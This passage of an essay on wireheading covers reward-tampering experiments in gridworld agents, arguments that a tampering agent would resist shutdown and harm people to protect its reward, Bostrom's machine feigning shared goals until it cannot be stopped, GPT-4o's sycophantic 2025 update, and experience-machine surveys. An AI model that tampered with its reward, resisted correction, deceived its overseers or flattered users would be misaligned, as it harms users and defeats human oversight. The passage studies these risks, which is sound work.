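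Some agents also had an action that instantly set all three needs to zero. Agents trained with PPO learned the task in 2 of 80 runs when they had this action and in 71 of 80 when they didn't. They learned a second, similar task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and in 20 of 20 without it.

The result resembles the ten-step example, but here giving up the task was never the best strategy. On every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could collect a total reward of at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and finishing the task. The agents that failed collected only about 0.7. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in two of the four main settings they pressed the reset less often than they would have by choosing at random.

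Metoyer's explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that random behaviour was already good enough. An agent that picks among seven actions at random presses the reset about once every seven steps, which keeps its needs low and earns nearly all of the 0.75. The reward for reaching the goal comes so rarely that it has little effect on learning. Everitt and colleagues' analysis would not have predicted this failure, because it covers what an agent gains by tampering, not what it learns when it can tamper.

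A small penalty for each press made a large difference. In one setting, agents learned the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had expected the 0.1 penalty to fail. The fix requires designers to know which action is tampering and be able to penalize it, which was easy here because Metoyer had built the action into the grid.

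### Neglect and self-protection

Niven's addicts die because they stop looking after themselves. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent that tampered with its reward would instead act to protect its supply, so it could harm people as well as being useless to its owners.

The ten-step example shows why. If someone switches the machine off for one step, an honest worker loses 1 unit of reward and a successful tamperer loses 10. Tampering has made every remaining step more valuable, so the agent has more reason to prevent interruptions. People are an obvious source of interruptions, since they will want to repair the reward signal once they notice the tampering. Yampolskiy's list of dangers includes a machine that subdues or kills people to prevent this.

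Ring and Orseau reached a related result by letting the world alter or erase the agent's code. In the simple case they analysed, an agent with a delusion box can always give itself the maximum reward, so only the loss of its code can reduce its reward. The best reward-maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use but note that, unlike a drug user, the agent can still reason and, because it needs to fake only the reward, receive accurate information about the world.

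Most of Niven's wireheads stop caring about the future once the current is on, but a reward-maximizer tries to maximize its total future reward, so it has to keep itself running to collect it. Louis Wu, whose timer kept him alive between sessions, resembles such a machine more than Jennison does. But the danger depends on the agent planning for later reward, and Turner doubts that ordinary training produces agents that do. Metoyer's agents did nothing to protect their access to the reset, but nobody in their grid could take it away.

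## Wireheading as a machine making people happy

AI researchers also use "wireheading" for cases where a machine stimulates people's brains rather than tampering with its own reward. One name for this is hedonic-optimization failure, in which a system with the goal of maximizing happiness produces pleasant brain states and discards whatever else people value. Unlike reward tampering, which corrupts the score, this failure may leave the score accurate, because people may really feel as good as it indicates.

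The best-known example is in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people. John Danaher, a philosopher like Bostrom, explains it in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. A machine told to make people smile could paralyse their faces in a permanent grin. If its programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it could keep people in constant bliss with electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation".

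Stories about wishes have long worked this way. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, mentions genies and King Midas. One commenter there adds that a genie twists the wish on purpose, while the machine only pursues its goal and ignores everything the goal leaves out.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system's goal is to maximize some measure of human happiness.
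2. Direct stimulation raises that measure more cheaply than improving people's lives does.
3. People in that condition lack things that people value.
4. So the designers gave the system the wrong goal.

### Would anyone choose this goal?

Bostrom uses happiness only as an example, and thinks that justice, freedom or self-development would cause similar trouble. AI companies don't build chatbots with the single goal of maximizing happiness, but they do train them partly on how people rate the answers, and a rating largely measures how pleased the user was.

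In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people and encouraged plans that it should have questioned. OpenAI said in May that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

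Flattery is much milder than stimulating the brain with electrodes, but the case shows that a company can push a system toward maximizing pleasure without intending to, by rewarding whatever people like in the moment. Such a mistake need not be a disaster if people can still correct it. Users complained, and OpenAI still had the old model to go back to, whereas Bostrom's machine is too powerful for anyone to correct.

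The two AI senses of wireheading begin to overlap when the reward comes from users' ratings. The user is then part of the mechanism that produces the reward, so a system that clouds the user's judgement to get a better rating is also tampering with its own reward.

*Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) suggests a route to wireheading that doesn't require a programmer's mistake. People with a capable AI might keep asking it to make each situation a little better, and end up asking for ever more pleasant experiences.

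### Is stimulation the cheapest way?

Wireheading people is currently very expensive. Deep brain stimulation, the medical procedure for implanting electrodes, costs $30,000 to $50,000 by Turchin and Denkenberger's figures and carries a 3 per cent risk of bleeding in the brain. Treating eight billion people would cost between $240 trillion and $400 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year. A system limited to present-day means would do better to flatter people, which costs almost nothing.

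Bostrom is concerned with a machine that could make the surgery cheap. It would also have to compare how high each method can raise the score. Ordinary happiness is hard to maximize, because people get used to good fortune, want incompatible things and lose those they love. Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a 2013 version of the argument by Luke Muehlhauser, that a machine could more easily rewire people to be happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than run a utopia for them as they are.

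The premise is plausible for a machine that powerful, but the result depends on how the machine measures happiness. Electrical stimulation of the brain can make an animal want something without liking it more. A machine that measured happiness by how eagerly people sought the next pulse could therefore get a perfect score while giving them little pleasure. Even someone who cares only about pleasure would call that a failure.

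### Wouldn't the machine know better?

In a passage that Danaher quotes, Bostrom accepts that a machine clever enough to do all this might know that nobody had meant it to. But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it would use that knowledge only to pursue its goal. It might, for example, pretend to share their intentions until they could no longer stop it. Danaher thinks that this argument has "significant epistemic costs". If good behaviour can always be a pretence, it is hard to see what evidence could count in a machine's favour.

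Loosemore objects to the design the story assumes, in which a machine pursues one simple goal whatever else it knows. He would have the machine test every plan against many constraints drawn from the context, so people's horror at the electrodes could be enough to rule them out. This would help, but if the constraints are strict, the machine may find no acceptable plan, and if it can trade them off against each other, the outcome depends on how much weight each one gets.

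Today's language models learn from human writing and human ratings, and they can easily explain why a person who wants to be happy isn't asking for brain surgery. It is less certain that training makes them act on what they know. GPT-4o, for example, flattered users even though it could presumably have explained what was wrong with flattery.

### What the electrodes leave out

Yudkowsky's *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) argues that happiness is not the only thing worth having. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than the real work. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

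He accepts that happiness plays a part in most decisions, but reducing all value to happiness would require showing that nothing else ever counts for its own sake, which is much harder. He agrees that experience matters too, and would see no value in beautiful pictures on a screen in a locked room that nobody ever enters. He thinks a discovery has its full value only when someone really makes it and enjoys it. He also cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts, and thinks an "external puppet master" would make an outcome worse even if nobody noticed.

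These are one man's values, and Stock evidently didn't share them. The usual evidence that most people do share them is a thought experiment Robert Nozick published in 1974, which *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reproduces. In it, neuropsychologists offer to stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick expected most people to refuse. Many philosophers took the refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about living in reality because it really is valuable.

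### The surveys

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested a rival explanation, that people prefer the life they already have. He reversed the choice by asking students to imagine that they were already in a simulation and could leave. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologizes for a mix-up, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Some students read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Another version stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew.

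In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to completely remove people's preference for the familiar. His subjects advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland kept Boris but made both halves of his life equally enjoyable. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked people about a machine for themselves, and then about the same machine when all their family and friends had chosen machines of their own.

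| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for a millionaire's life | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay, or leave for an unfamiliar life | 59% |
| Weijers (2013) | For Boris, machine more enjoyable | 55% |
| Rowland | For Boris, both equally enjoyable | 10% |
| Weijers (2018) | For oneself | 42% |
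| Weijers (2018) | For oneself, family and friends gone too | 68% |

Half of the students in De Brigard's Monaco group turned down a real life there, which they would not have done if people simply valued reality above everything. His evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, though. The prison and Monaco groups had only 24 students each, so a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure of 30 or 70. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13 per cent when De Brigard reversed the choice, but that figure comes from the prison version, where reality meant a cell.

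Leaving the machine could also mean losing everyone you know. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and Weijers's later results support it. When family and friends were out of reach either way, the share of people who would plug in rose from 42 to 68 per cent. Attachment to particular people therefore explains some of the apparent preference for reality or the status quo.

Hedonists reply that the surveys show no widespread intuition against hedonism, according to *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018). If bias explains why people refuse Nozick's offer, their refusal is poor evidence that reality is valuable. De Brigard still defends the bias explanation in a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*.

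Rowland answers that people may value reality but value pleasure more. That would explain why far more students stayed in the machine when leaving meant prison than when it meant Monaco. When pleasure was equal, 73 of his 81 subjects chose the real life for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he gave them no way to say that the lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A harder problem is that choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure when pleasure is equal, so even a person who thinks there is only a tiny chance that reality matters should choose it. The 90 per cent result shows that people give reality some weight, but it is weak evidence of how much.

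The dispute matters less to the argument about AI than it might seem, because Nozick's machine offers far more than Bostrom's electrodes. The experience machine gives a person the appearance of friends, work, setbacks and projects, while the electrodes supply only pleasure, with nothing for it to be about. Anyone who refuses the experience machine because it lacks real friends has the same reason to refuse the electrodes. Someone who accepts it may still refuse the electrodes because they want at least the appearance of a life. None of the surveys in the table asked about pleasure alone. They also asked people to choose, whereas Bostrom's machine gives people no choice.

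A strict hedonist can call the outcome a success if the current produces real pleasure. For everyone else, the third premise looks sound, and the conclusion follows as long as the people who set the goal would be appalled by the result.

### Pearce's alternative

The British philosopher David Pearce shares the hedonist's view of value but doesn't want people to wirehead. His *The Hedonistic Imperative* describes value as a "biologically maximisable" kind of experience. His overriding aim is to abolish suffering in all sentient life, and beyond that he wants to make life much happier. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, which sets out his position on wireheading.com, predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make this possible within a few centuries. It dismisses drugs and electrodes as "dirty and inelegant stopgaps".

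A wirehead stays at one level of pleasure whatever happens. Pearce proposes "gradients" of well-being, in which people's moods still rise and fall but never drop as low as suffering. Animals now rely on pain and pleasure to know what to avoid and what to seek, but they could rely on differences between good and better feelings instead. A person might feel merely content after a mistake and superb after a success. People could therefore stay curious, learn from experience and care for one another, none of which a wirehead does while the current is on.

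The website also says that stimulation of the pleasure centres never loses its appeal. This is too strong, because some rats slowed down after a few hours and some patients wanted no more. A more serious problem is that gradients are useful mainly to people who have to look after themselves. A machine that fed and protected people could keep them alive without gradients, and if its only goal were to maximize pleasant experience, it would have a reason to keep everyone at maximum pleasure. Pearce's plan avoids this as long as people carry it out and keep caring about more than the total amount of pleasure.

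### Who holds the switch

Niven's tasp fits Bostrom's example better than the droud does in one important way. The target of a tasp has no say in being stimulated, and neither would the people in Bostrom's example, whereas Louis Wu could ration the current from his own droud. Alignment writers don't seem to have made this comparison. The Niven story in Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary is about the droud, and neither his 2007 essay nor Turchin and Denkenberger's paper mentions the tasp.

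The comparison helps separate two complaints about the electrodes. One is that a life of pure pleasure is empty. The other is that somebody else has taken charge of that life. The second complaint applies even when the pleasure is brief and harmless, as it usually is in the tasp pranks. A machine that supplied richer pleasures could avoid the first complaint and still be open to the second.

Nessus, however, uses pleasure to get obedience, as he does with Prill. Bostrom's machine has no further use for the people it has made happy, so it resembles the prankster more than Nessus. The hardware used to murder Owen Jennison is an even closer match, but the machine would presumably keep people alive so that they stay happy.

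### Could people do it to themselves?

Turchin and Denkenberger worry mainly about people who choose the pleasure. They expect ways of stimulating the brain to become cheaper, stronger and more numerous, from new drugs and implants to games that an AI tunes to each player. Some methods might spread as pure knowledge, which police can't seize at a border. If enough people stopped working, having children and looking after their health, society could decline, and another disaster might then destroy it. They don't think wireheading alone is likely to cause human extinction.

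Much of their evidence comes from existing addictions, and they concede that most people never try hard drugs even when they are available. Their account of the rats is also careless. Early in the paper they say Olds and Milner's animals eventually died of exhaustion, but later they say that the experimenters killed the animals for examination and that nobody has measured starvation. The paper gives no probability for the decline it describes and leaves its definition of "reward-stimulating technology overhang" unfinished.

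The argument's own conditions make the catastrophe harder to reach. A method that killed quickly would frighten people off, and one that killed very slowly would give society time to adapt, so the danger is a method that spreads widely before anyone recognizes the harm. Variety also offers some protection, because a person who pursues many different pleasures is living something like an ordinary life.

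They also expect natural selection to favour people who can resist, as it does over eight hundred years in Niven's history of the wire, but ask whether it would work in time. Turchin and Denkenberger thought in 2018 that an explosion of brain-stimulating technologies could come within ten to thirty years. On that schedule, laws and customs would have to protect people from wireheading long before selection could.
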